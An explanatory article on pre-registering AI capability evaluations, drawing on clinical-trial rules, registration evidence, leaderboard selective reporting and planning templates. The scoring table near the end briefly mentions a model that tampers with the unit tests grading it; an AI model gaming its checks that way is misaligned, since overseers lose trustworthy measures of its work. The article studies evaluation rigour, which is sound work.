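# Pre-registering AI capability evaluations and resolving conflicts with fixed benchmarks

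## What a capability evaluation is and what clinical trials fix in advance

Pre-registration means writing down and time-stamping what a study will measure, on which data and with which analysis, before the results exist. It is routine in clinical trials, and people who test AI models have started to adopt it. An invented example shows why it might be useful. An evaluator gives a model 200 data-analysis tasks. On one task, the model answers 412, but the stored answer is 421. The evaluator recounts by hand and finds that the model was right, because whoever wrote the stored answer forgot to remove nine duplicate rows. The evaluator must then decide whether to change the score.

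Correcting only this task could bias the score upward, even though the correction seems obviously right. The evaluator recounted this task because the model had failed it, and did not recount the tasks the model passed. If some of those also have wrong stored answers, and the model made the same mistake as the person who wrote them, the score is too high and nobody will find out. The evaluator also knew before deciding that the correction would raise the score. People who run drug trials face much the same decision when they discover that a patient should never have enrolled, and trial statisticians have worked out rules for when such decisions are safe.

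### From a task to a reported number

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The term covers the tasks, the conditions of the run, the scoring and the report.

The evaluator first chooses a model version and records its exact identifier and the date of the run, because developers sometimes change a model without changing its product name. The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records its outputs. In the 200-task example, the harness gives the model a data file and a question (how many customers placed a second order in March?), lets it write and run code, and stops it after twenty minutes. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that the evaluator uses to draw out the model's best performance. The same model can look weak or strong depending on how much work the evaluator puts into elicitation, so a low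 score is hard to interpret without a description of what was done.

The harness stores the model's outputs, which are its final answers and usually a record of its steps. A grader then compares each output with the answer key. The key may be a list of reference answers, as here, a set of software tests, or a rubric for marking essays. The grader may be a short script, a person or another AI model. If the model gets 120 of the 200 tasks right, the evaluator reports 60 percent. If the tasks are a random sample of tasks of this kind, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 67 percent. Correcting one reference answer moves the score by only half a point, but correcting fourteen in the model's favour raises it by seven points, about as much as the margin of error.

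A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed answer key and metric (such as the share of tasks solved), that people use to compare models. It often leaves the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools and the budget to whoever runs it, and it doesn't restrict which scores they publish.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a score. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3, one try gives 30 percent and five tries give 83 percent. Both figures are correct, but the higher one describes the model's usefulness only to someone who can recognise a right answer among five. If an evaluator computes both figures and then picks one for the headline, readers of the headline cannot see that choice.

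*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations, describes several such choices. A developer can report only the benchmarks on which its system does well, compare it with rivals only where it looks better, or pick the most favourable metric after seeing the results. It can also test a model on benchmark tasks or answers that were in its training data, a problem called contamination, so that the benchmark may test memory instead of skill. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the documents in which large developers describe how they tested a model, and found very little about why the developer chose those benchmarks or whether it had run others and left them out. This doesn't prove that anyone selected results, but an outsider cannot rule it out.

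### What a trial fixes, and when

In the standard drug trial, patients are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor the staff who treat and assess them know who got which. Unblinding is when the statisticians learn the assignments. Many of the rules below depend on when this happens.

The basic text is the FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the American edition of a guideline written for regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Two checklists apply principles of this kind to trial documents. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a trial's protocol, its full written plan, should cover. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for the final report. Largely the same people wrote both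 checklists and matched the wording, which makes it easier to compare a trial's report with its protocol.

Before the first patient enrols, the team enters the trial in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The short entry has an identifying number and a date, and it names the primary outcome, the one measurement that the main claim will be based on. (Trial statisticians also say "primary variable" or "primary endpoint".) Under FDA's E9 there should generally be only one, because each additional outcome gives a useless drug another chance to look effective. Suppose that chance is 5 percent for any single outcome. If a team measures twenty independent outcomes and reports whichever came out best, the chance that the drug looks effective is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The team can also include secondary outcomes, but it names them in advance too and keeps them few.

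A trial's outcome must be defined precisely, because "mortality" could mean the proportion of patients alive on day 28 or a comparison of whole survival curves, and the two can disagree. Chan and colleagues therefore ask trial teams to specify the variable, the form in which the analysis uses it (such as a final value or a change from baseline), how it is aggregated across patients, and the time point. The team also states its sample size and the assumptions behind it, and plans in advance any interim analysis, which is a look at the comparison before the trial ends. A team that can look at any time and stop when the results are favorable will find effects too often.

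Even a precisely defined outcome doesn't settle how to count every patient. A patient may die before having any chance to recover, or stop taking the drug in the second week. Since the ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), regulators have asked for an estimand, an exact statement of the effect the trial is meant to estimate, including how such events count. In AI evaluations, similar events can interrupt a run. The harness may crash, or the model may reach the time limit with half an answer. "Share of tasks solved" is ambiguous until somebody decides whether to count those runs as failures, treat them as missing data or repeat them.

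The detailed calculations go into a statistical analysis plan, which the statisticians may write after the protocol but must finish before unblinding. FDA's E9 requires the team to keep formal records of when it finalised the plan and when it broke the blind, so anyone can check which came first.

The blind review takes place between the last observation on the last patient and the unblinding. The team checks the data for errors, decides which records to exclude and what counts as an outlier, and updates the analysis plan if necessary. Staff who have already seen unblinded interim results do not take part. This is the closest a trial comes to the evaluator's problem with the answer 421, because somebody has found a fault in the data and has to decide what to do about it. In a trial, they must decide before anyone can tell which way the decision will move the result.

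Under E9, a team can exclude patients who turn out not to have met an entry criterion without risking bias only if it measured the criterion before randomisation, can detect violations completely objectively, scrutinises every patient equally, and excludes every violation it finds. An evaluator who rechecks only the failed tasks does not scrutinise every task equally. A two-sided audit corrects this by checking passed as well as failed items, so that corrections can raise or lower the score. Re-scoring means applying the corrected answer key to the stored outputs without running the model again.

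Sometimes patients and doctors inevitably know who got which treatment, as when one group has surgery and the other takes pills. E9 then calls for assessors who take no part in the treatment and do not know the allocation. Keeping the allocation from them depends partly on restricting access to files. ACRO's *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), an industry guide, includes newer ICH rules that require the parties to a trial to document who may see unblinded information and by what procedure.

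A deviation is any difference between what the team registered and what it did. An amendment is a dated change to the plan that leaves the earlier version readable. Hopewell and colleagues want the final report to list and explain important changes, including any outcome or analysis that the team had not specified beforehand. An analysis is confirmatory if the team fixed it before seeing results and exploratory if the team chose it afterwards. These rules allow exploratory analysis, and most trials do some, but a team must label it and cannot base its main claim on it.

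### A trial that changed its primary outcome

The ACTT-1 trial tested the antiviral drug remdesivir on 1,062 adults in hospital with Covid-19. It began in February 2020, when doctors knew very little about the course of the disease. The first registered outcome was the patient's condition on day 15, on a seven-point scale. According to the registry history in *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, a systematic review, the team moved to an eight-point scale on 20 March, and two days later the trial's statisticians proposed using the time a patient took to recover, within about four weeks, as the outcome instead.

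They made the change because data from outside the trial suggested that Covid-19 could last longer than people had thought, so a single assessment on day 15 might be too early. The statisticians did not know who was receiving the drug. Only 72 patients had enrolled, and there were no interim results. The team finalised the amendment on 2 April, more than three weeks before the monitoring board reviewed the results, and kept the day-15 measure as the key secondary outcome.

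The change looked much worse from outside. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fauci’s announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (2020) describes the writer's surprise at learning that the primary outcome had changed on ClinicalTrials.gov only about two weeks before the announcement. Suspicion was reasonable, because comparing two registry versions shows the dates and wording but not whether the people behind the change had seen any results. Settling that required the fuller record of who proposed the change and what they knew at the time.

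It also helped that the team published both outcomes. *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* (Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues), the trial's final report, gives a median recovery time of 10 days with the drug and 15 with placebo. On the original day-15 measure, the odds of improvement were 1.5 times as high with the drug (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 1.9). A reader who distrusts the switch can ignore it and still find a benefit. One expert consulted by the Science Media Centre called the change "unfortunate" but did not think it altered the interpretation of the trial.

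The prior plan also limited what the trial could establish. Fewer patients died in the remdesivir group, but Chan-Tack's *Clinical Review* of the drug for the FDA cautioned that mortality was neither the primary nor the key secondary outcome, and that the mortality comparisons within subgroups had not been specified in advance.

Changing a trial's primary outcome can cause statistical problems even when the reason comes from outside the trial. In *Group-Sequential Designs With an Externally-Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025) consider a trial that switches to a new outcome after running interim tests on the old one. If the two outcomes are correlated, an ordinary test of the new one produces too many false positives, so they work out stricter thresholds to compensate. ACTT-1 avoided this problem because its outcome changed before any interim test.

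The team made later changes after seeing results. Version 3.0 of the *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) from NIAID, the US institute that ran the trial, is dated 29 May, a month after the interim findings became public. The team states this order of events plainly in the introduction and lists every change in a closing section. Readers can give the April amendment full weight and treat the May edits more warily only because both are dated.

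### Registration, registered reports and held-out test sets

Registration by itself puts a time-stamped plan on record. Nobody has to approve the plan or even read it, so even a vague plan can be registered.

A registered report adds reviewers, who read the methods and analysis plan before the results exist. A journal can then accept the paper in principle, whatever the findings. Hilda Bastian, in PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* (2024), traces the model to the psychologist Chris Chambers, around 2013, and counts more than 350 journals that have adopted it. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which started in 2021, reviews plans outside any journal, and about three dozen journals have agreed to accept work that passes. Review delays the start of a study, and the format suits a single study better than a programme that will yield several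 papers from one plan. Bastian also reports a worry from a workshop she attended that researchers whose plans are rejected may never do the study.

A held-out test set is a set of tasks that the evaluator keeps from model developers so that they cannot train a model on the answers or tune a system to the tasks. Registration instead limits what the evaluator can do, so neither safeguard replaces the other. Even with secret tasks, an evaluator can try ten prompts and publish the best score. Registration does not prevent this different problem: the evaluator may follow the plan exactly but use public tasks whose answers the model saw in training. Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to catch, since few people outside can see the tasks, and a wrong stored answer like 421 may go unnoticed for longer.

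## Deciding which clinical-trial practices to adopt

A full trial protocol takes weeks to write, and an evaluator may have only a few months with a model before its successor appears. It therefore makes sense to ask first what registration has achieved in fields that already use it. Its record there is encouraging but weaker than one might expect for such a widespread practice.

### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

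Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, while none of the earlier teams had.

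Registration may have stopped researchers from picking whichever outcome looked best. In support of this, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have counted as successes, close to the 57 percent of the earlier period.

But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for one rival explanation, that later trials faced tougher comparisons, because the share of trials with a placebo hardly changed. They say that their design cannot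 show cause. Their tables also show that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so many of those teams probably registered when their trials were already under way. A firmer test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, but this sample has no such pairs.

Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the final report with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made that comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting checklist, yet 58 of the 67 trials broke its rules on outcomes. The trial teams had named 97 primary outcomes in advance and reported 74 of them correctly (76 percent). They also reported 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were not in their plans. Goldacre and colleagues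 counted declared changes as correct, so these figures measure only undeclared changes.

The COMPare team sent journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials with misreported outcomes, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Nobody could have detected the switched outcomes without the trials' plans on record. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours. An AI evaluator can spare readers most of that work by ending the report with a list of each registered outcome and its result.

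In psychology, the largest differences come from registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary studies. The first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary studies. In parapsychology, *Registered reports* (Wiseman and colleagues, 2019) found significant results in 8 percent of tests from registered reports (11 of 131) and 28 percent of tests from other papers (66 of 232).

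These gaps probably overstate the effect of a plan by itself, because a journal that accepts papers before seeing the results also publishes failures that might otherwise not appear. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) left out registered reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The share of positive results was practically the same, at 69 and 68 percent. The preregistered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more than twice as many justified their sample size with a calculation.

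This comparison also has weaknesses. Researchers who choose to register may be more careful to begin with. Van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every statistical result in the unregistered papers, including minor ones, which probably lowered those papers' share of positive results and could have hidden a difference. Schäfer and Schwarz (*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, 2019) did find smaller effects in preregistered studies, with a median correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.36 in the rest. However, they sampled the two groups separately and did not match them.

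The amount of detail in a plan may explain some of the disagreement. In a PLOS Blogs account of a 2024 workshop, Bastian reports that Abel Brodeur and colleagues analyzed economics trials and found fewer signs of p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result) in those with a full analysis plan. Registration alone made no visible difference. Bastian also reports that Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 early preregistered psychology studies and found that only 3 either followed their plans completely or disclosed every departure. AI evaluators should probably expect little from a registration that is vague or unchecked.

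### Where an evaluation differs from a trial

Statisticians who compare methods of data analysis can think of the datasets as patients and the methods as treatments. In a capability evaluation, the tasks are the patients and the models are the treatments. By this analogy, an evaluator needs entry criteria for tasks and cannot drop a task afterwards because a favoured model failed it. A program that guesses at random can serve as a kind of placebo.

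AI evaluations differ from clinical trials in several ways that limit the analogy. In a simple two-group trial, each patient gets one treatment, and nobody can see how the same person would have done on the other. An evaluator can give every task to every model and start each attempt with an exact copy of the model that has no memory of the last one. Many groups reuse the same benchmark for years, whereas patients don't take part in hundreds of trials. Developers can also train a model on published tasks before it is tested, which has no equivalent in a drug trial. Finally, evaluators have no list of all the world's data-analysis tasks to sample from at random, so a confidence interval describes only tasks like those they collected.

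The table sorts the main trial practices with these differences in mind.

| Trial practice | Verdict | What it becomes in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One exactly defined primary outcome | Carries over | The metric, the number of attempts and the way scores combine |
| Entry criteria, with no removals afterwards | Carries over | Criteria for tasks, with a rule for faulty ones |
| Rules for patients who drop out | Carries over | Rules for crashes, refusals and time limits |
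| Dated amendments and a list of deviations | Carries over | The same |
| Labels for confirmatory and exploratory analysis | Carries over | The same |
| Sample size | Needs changing | Separate numbers for tasks and for runs per task |
| Interim analysis | Needs changing | A pilot on separate tasks |
| Blinding | Needs changing | Graders and auditors who don't know which model produced an answer |
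| Placebo | Needs changing | Random guessing or an older model |
| A treatment fixed in advance | Needs changing | A fixed budget for finding the best prompt and tools |
| Outside review of the plan | Needs changing | One review for a plan that serves several models |
| Random allocation to groups | Does not fit | Every model attempts every task |
| A board that can stop the trial to protect patients | Does not fit | No patients, though an agent with internet access needs other safeguards |

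The clinical-trial practices that apply to AI evaluations are all the more useful because evaluations are quick and inexpensive to repeat. An evaluator can often run one five times in an afternoon and publish only the best result, which a trial team can't easily do.

Sample-size calculations from clinical trials need adapting for AI evaluations because evaluators can easily run a model on the same task many times. Suppose that a model always solves 100 of the 200 data-analysis tasks, never solves 60, and solves the remaining 40 half the time. Its expected score is 60 percent. With *n* tasks and *k* runs per task, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*), where *B* is the variance between tasks, 0.19, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task, 0.05. One run per task, or 200 runs in total, gives a margin of 6.8 points. Ten runs per task, or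 2,000 in total, only reduce it to 6.1. The extra runs average out chance variation on the 40 uncertain tasks, but they don't reduce the error that comes from which tasks the evaluator happened to collect. Doubling the number of tasks, with one run each, reduces the margin to 4.8 points.

Clinical trials blind patients partly because patients can improve when they believe they received the real drug. This placebo effect doesn't apply to models, but people who grade essays or decide whether a benchmark's stored answer is wrong can still favour a model they like, so it's worth hiding the model's name from them.

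Outside review is hard to schedule when developers replace their models within months. An evaluator can request review of the plan once, when the tasks are ready, and then reuse the plan for each new model with a new date and model identifier.

The most important difference between clinical trials and capability evaluations is how they should treat the search for a high score. A drug company that tried ten doses and published only the best result would mislead doctors. But an evaluator testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer system wants to know the most the model can do, because a persistent user might eventually find a better prompt. Fixing one mediocre prompt in advance would make the model seem safer than it is.

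The evaluator can instead register how many prompts the team may try, with what computing budget and on which tasks. Suppose ten prompts are equally good for the model in the example above. An evaluator who tries all ten on the same 200 tasks and reports the best score will overstate the model's performance by about 2.4 points on average, purely through luck. If the evaluator searches on one set of tasks and then scores the winning prompt once on another set, this overstatement disappears and any real improvement remains. Drug developers do something similar when they look for a dose in early trials and confirm it in a new one.

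### Why a fixed test set is not a registration

A fixed benchmark prevents changes to the tasks and answers, but it does not replace registration because it leaves open which question the evaluator will use the data to answer, how many attempts are allowed, and which attempts are made public.

The choice of question can greatly affect how well a model appears to perform. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe an attempt to predict how widely posts spread on social media. A model can be right almost 100 percent of the time about whether a post will get at least ten reposts, but the same kind of model on the same data explains only about 35 percent of the variation in the number of reposts. Few posts reach ten reposts, so a model that always answered "no" would also do very well on the first task. Hofman and colleagues therefore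 propose registering twice, once before training a model, to fix the question and the metric, and again before opening the test data. They tried a template for this with machine-learning researchers, several of whom might have produced biased estimates without it.

Repeated use creates a different problem, because it can raise scores on one test without raising them on new ones. A participant who knows none of the answers to a test of 200 yes-or-no questions could submit 51 random answer sheets, see the score of each, and reverse all the answers on any sheet that scores below half. Taking the majority answer to each question would then score about 65 percent on this test, but 50 percent on any new one. Developers rarely do this on purpose, but a team that keeps every small change that raises its score is doing a milder version of it.

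Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed one remedy for this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They put a filter between the analyst and the test data. If a result on the training data agrees with the test data, the analyst learns only that it agrees. If the two differ, the analyst sees the test result with random noise added. Because each answer reveals so little about the test data, the analyst can ask a very large number of questions before the test set stops giving reliable results.

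In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar safeguard for competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions *k*, while the Ladder's grows no faster than (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), where *n* is the number of test items. The practical benefit is less clear, since Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the real competition they studied. Neither method works for a public benchmark, because both need an organiser who controls access to the answers.

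The evidence of selective publication is clearer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

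To test how much a developer could gain by keeping the better of two scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was just noise, but keeping the higher score would still move the developer up four places. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

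It's harder to say how much any developer gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions. Their paper is also inconsistent about its simulation. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on any of this.

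"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena's organisers had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, although the official list named only 47. Its recommendations include publishing every score, without letting providers withdraw any, and setting a public limit on how many private versions a provider can test at once, such as three. A trial registry works in much the same way, because it records a study before anyone knows whether the result is favourable.

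### Objections to registering AI evaluations

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far an experimenter's choices can move a conclusion. Vaccaro tested anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine language models, three sets of background instructions, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers produced 2,430 versions of one experiment. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick versions that show human-like anchoring in three families of models, and readers would take this for a robust finding.

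As Vaccaro says, the simulation is only an illustration. Its full range exaggerates how much freedom a researcher has when studying a single model, and some of that range may reflect real differences in how much anchoring the nine models and five questions produce. But even with one model and one question, a researcher can still choose among 54 versions.

In a 2023 paper that Vaccaro quotes, Horton and colleagues questioned the value of registering cheap experiments. If a run costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that high costs used to limit the search for a pleasing result, and that something else must now limit it. Researchers who reanalyse published studies now commonly register their reviews, even though that work is also cheap.

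Horton and colleagues have a point when anyone can run the alternatives. A reader who doubts a small public test of a downloadable model can try other prompts. Sharing the code helps less than it seems to, because it reproduces only the version of the test that the evaluator published, not the versions they abandoned. Outsiders also can't repeat a test that uses secret tasks or a withdrawn model, and long tasks for AI agents can cost far more than a dollar to run.

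Despite its title, *The Case Against Registered Reports* (Gundersen, 2021) ends up in favour of them. Gundersen looked at the top twenty AI journals and found that eighteen encouraged researchers to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. Gundersen acknowledges that the format won't suit all AI research, because theoretical work has no experiment to register, exploratory work has no hypothesis yet, review takes time in a fast field, and most AI conferences have a single deadline. *Taming the Beast* recommends the format for applied machine learning. Registering a plan without having it reviewed avoids the review delay.

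A dishonest evaluator could run everything first and then register the version that worked. This is harder to prevent than in a trial, where hospitals and patients know when the study began. Vaccaro proposes requiring evaluators to declare how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, so that anyone hiding earlier attempts would have to lie explicitly. That may deter some people, but it can't show whether a declaration is true. It would be safer to prevent early runs, for instance by having someone else hold the tasks until the plan is registered.

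Others worry that a plan will discourage discovery, since people find many surprising abilities while just playing with a model. A plan allows exploration, but people may feel more restricted than they are. Bastian heard this concern at the workshop too. The evaluator can reduce the risk by setting aside time in the plan to read outputs with no particular question in mind.

Finally, any single plan is somewhat arbitrary, because another prompt may look just as reasonable as the one registered. An evaluator can register several prompts and a rule for combining their scores, such as reporting the average and the worst, and then publish all the scores. This requires more evaluation runs and still covers only the prompts that somebody thought of, but readers can see how much the choice of prompt matters, which they couldn't see from a single score.

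### When to write a full plan, a light plan or none

An evaluator should write a full plan if people outside the team will rely on the score and the team still has choices that could change it. For example, the score might come from a safety test that could delay a release, or support a claim that one model is better than another. A plan is even more important if outsiders cannot repeat the test. Before the first scored run, the plan should fix the primary outcome, the tasks, the search budget, the scoring and the treatment of failed runs.

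A light plan is enough when a public benchmark and its standard harness leave few choices open, or when the result only guides the team's own work. One dated page can list the model identifier, the metric, the number of attempts and the rule for handling crashes. If the score is meant for the public, the team should also promise on that page to publish it, whatever it is. That promise may be the most valuable part of the plan, given the selective reporting of scores on Chatbot Arena.

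Evaluators don't need a pre-registered plan to debug a harness, try out prompts or look for unexpected abilities. They should log these runs but not use them for headline results. If they find something important, they should write a plan and test the finding again on tasks that weren't used to discover it.

The evaluator with the 200 data-analysis tasks needs a full plan because they wrote the answer key, can choose the prompt and the tools, and want to publish a score that readers will compare with other models' scores.

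## Writing the plan before the run

For each of the 200 data-analysis tasks in the example, the model writes a program, and a script runs it and compares its output with the answer key. The evaluator works for a company that will let its analysts use the model for routine questions if it solves at least 75 percent of the tasks on one attempt. The company will publish the score either way.

This leaves many choices open, such as what happens if the model refuses a task and how many prompts to try first. Published templates can help the evaluator find such gaps.

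### Templates and official guidance

PREP-Eval divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At step 3.2, before collecting any data, the evaluator deposits the plan in a time-stamped repository. At step 6.4, they add the final report and explain every change from the plan. Carro and colleagues regard these two deposits as the minimum. The first deposit can stay private or be shared only with a review board, which is useful when the plan describes a test of dangerous skills.

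PREP-Eval is looser than a trial protocol in two places. Pilot tests come after registration, at step 4.1, so an evaluator who discovers that a prompt is confusing must change a registered plan. At step 5.1, the evaluator explores the results and adjusts the analysis plan before carrying out the planned analysis. Trial statisticians make such adjustments while they are still blind, but the evaluator can see the scores, so any analysis changed at that point should count as exploratory. There is also little evidence yet of how the protocol works in practice, because five of its six worked examples apply it to studies that other researchers had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical.

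Vaccaro designed a template for behavioural experiments on AI models, such as the anchoring test. Researchers enter the exact model identifier, the settings, the limits on computing and retries, and the full text of every prompt. They also describe how they will treat refusals, name the version of any model that grades answers, and confirm that they have not started collecting data. If the design may change, they write the rule for changing it in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers switch to harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90 percent. Most behavioural experiments have no answer key, so a capability evaluator who uses this template should add the task version and a procedure for correcting the tasks.

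*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) starts from what readers need in a published result. It collects 730 recommendations from 52 papers and sorts them into five stages. The first two stages cover most of what belongs in a plan: the goals, pre-registration of the design, scoring, held-out tasks, pilots and contamination. But its online platform gathers only information likely to appear in published reports and leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries. An evaluator can therefore use the framework as a checklist but still has to register the plan elsewhere.

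The platform covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 96.5 percent of its results lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same thing, the outside groups had provided 16.6 percent of these details and the developers none. An evaluator who writes the settings into a plan will at least have them ready for the report.

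Official guidance makes many of the same points. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for public comment a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on benchmark tests that software runs and scores automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* groups the practices under choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST wants evaluators to write down what they are trying to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures the skill directly or is a proxy for it. It also wants them to give a margin of uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test. NIST treats the choice of whether to allow internet access as especially important, because a model with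 a browser may look up the answers.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI, built on this draft. It describes pre-registration as best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the team connects the model it will test. Drafting the report early helps because an empty results table quickly reveals any number that nobody has defined. However, the pre-registration advice is in the glossary, and the step-by-step instructions don't explain where to deposit a plan or how to record departures from it.

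### The claim, the model and the tasks

The plan begins with the claim that the evaluator hopes to support or reject. "The model is good at data analysis" is too broad for 200 tasks to test. A better version is "On one attempt, with twenty minutes and no internet access, this model version answers at least 75 percent of routine questions about a single customer table." The evaluator also lists what the tasks leave out, such as combining several messy files or asking a colleague what a question means. The evaluator then records the decision that depends on the claim next to it. PREP-Eval separates the claim from the decision because a team that only asks what to measure can easily forget why.

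The plan gives the model's exact identifier and the date of access. In Vaccaro's example, that means writing "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". For a downloadable model, the evaluator records a fingerprint of the exact file and any quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). Companies that host the same model can also run it at different precision or accept different amounts of text, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to name the host. It also suggests comparing a few early results with published scores to catch a faulty installation. In the example, the evaluator could run a small public benchmark before starting the 200 tasks.

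The tasks need a version number too. NAAIMES recommends the three-part numbers that programmers use, in which the last part changes when someone fixes a bug. If the 200 tasks start as version 1.0.0, correcting the stored answer 421 produces version 1.0.1, and readers can tell which answer key was used to compute a score. The evaluator also records who wrote the tasks, when, and whether anyone has published them, so readers can judge the risk of contamination.

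### Tuning on other tasks

A model may do badly only because it misunderstood the instructions, so the evaluator tries several combinations of prompt, tools and settings before the test. NAAIMES warns that trying these out on the final test items is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final test.

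These proportions would suit a collection of a thousand tasks better than one of 200. With 50 tasks left for the final test, a score of 70 percent would have a margin of error of almost 13 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. The evaluator in the example keeps all 200 tasks for the test and writes 60 more for development, using 5 to explore and 55 to tune.

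The evaluator then tries ten setups on the 55 tuning tasks and logs each change, the reason for it, and how the score moved. Fifty-five tasks are enough to expose a serious problem, such as a prompt that leads the model to submit programs in the wrong format, but too few to choose between two similar wordings. If random variation between runs is as large as in the earlier example, two equally good setups will typically differ by about 4 points on 55 tasks. When the top setups are that close, the evaluator might as well pick the simplest.

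After tuning, the evaluator copies the winning prompt into the plan word for word, attaches the log of all ten setups, and registers the plan. The model then gets one run on the 200 test tasks. If the search itself matters to readers, as when a safety team needs to show that it tried hard enough, the evaluator can register in two stages, first the tuning budget and then, before the test, the chosen setup.

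Using the same prompt for every model isn't always fair, because a prompt written for one model may not suit another, and a low score would then reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability. NAAIMES advises evaluators to always grade models identically, but to decide whether the prompts must also be identical based on the purpose of the test. Since the company wants to know what the model can do with reasonable preparation, later models will also get ten setups and the same 55 tuning tasks.

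MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service, announced in July 2026, in which developers submit models and NIST tests them on data it withholds from developers, so they can't train on it. This protects against contamination. Developers also have fewer ways to make their own models look better, because NIST supplies the metrics and the scoring.

### Comparing ways to score

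Every common way of scoring can pass wrong work and fail correct work, but each does so for different reasons.

| Method | How it can pass wrong work | How it can fail correct work | What to settle in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The model guesses, or makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key | The key is wrong, or the model writes "1,200" and the key has "1200" | Accepted formats and rounding |
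| Unit tests (small programs that check code) | The tests miss a case, or the model tampers with them | A test requires a detail that the task never mentioned | Hidden tests in files that the model can't change |
| Judge model | The answer is long and confident but wrong | The solution is correct but unusual | The judge's version and prompt, and a check against human grades |
| Human panel | Graders overlook an error or favour a model they recognise | Graders are tired or misread the rubric | Number of graders, hidden model names, a rule for disagreements |
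| Proof checker | The formal problem is easier than the intended one | The formal problem omits an assumption and is false | An independent reading of every formal problem |

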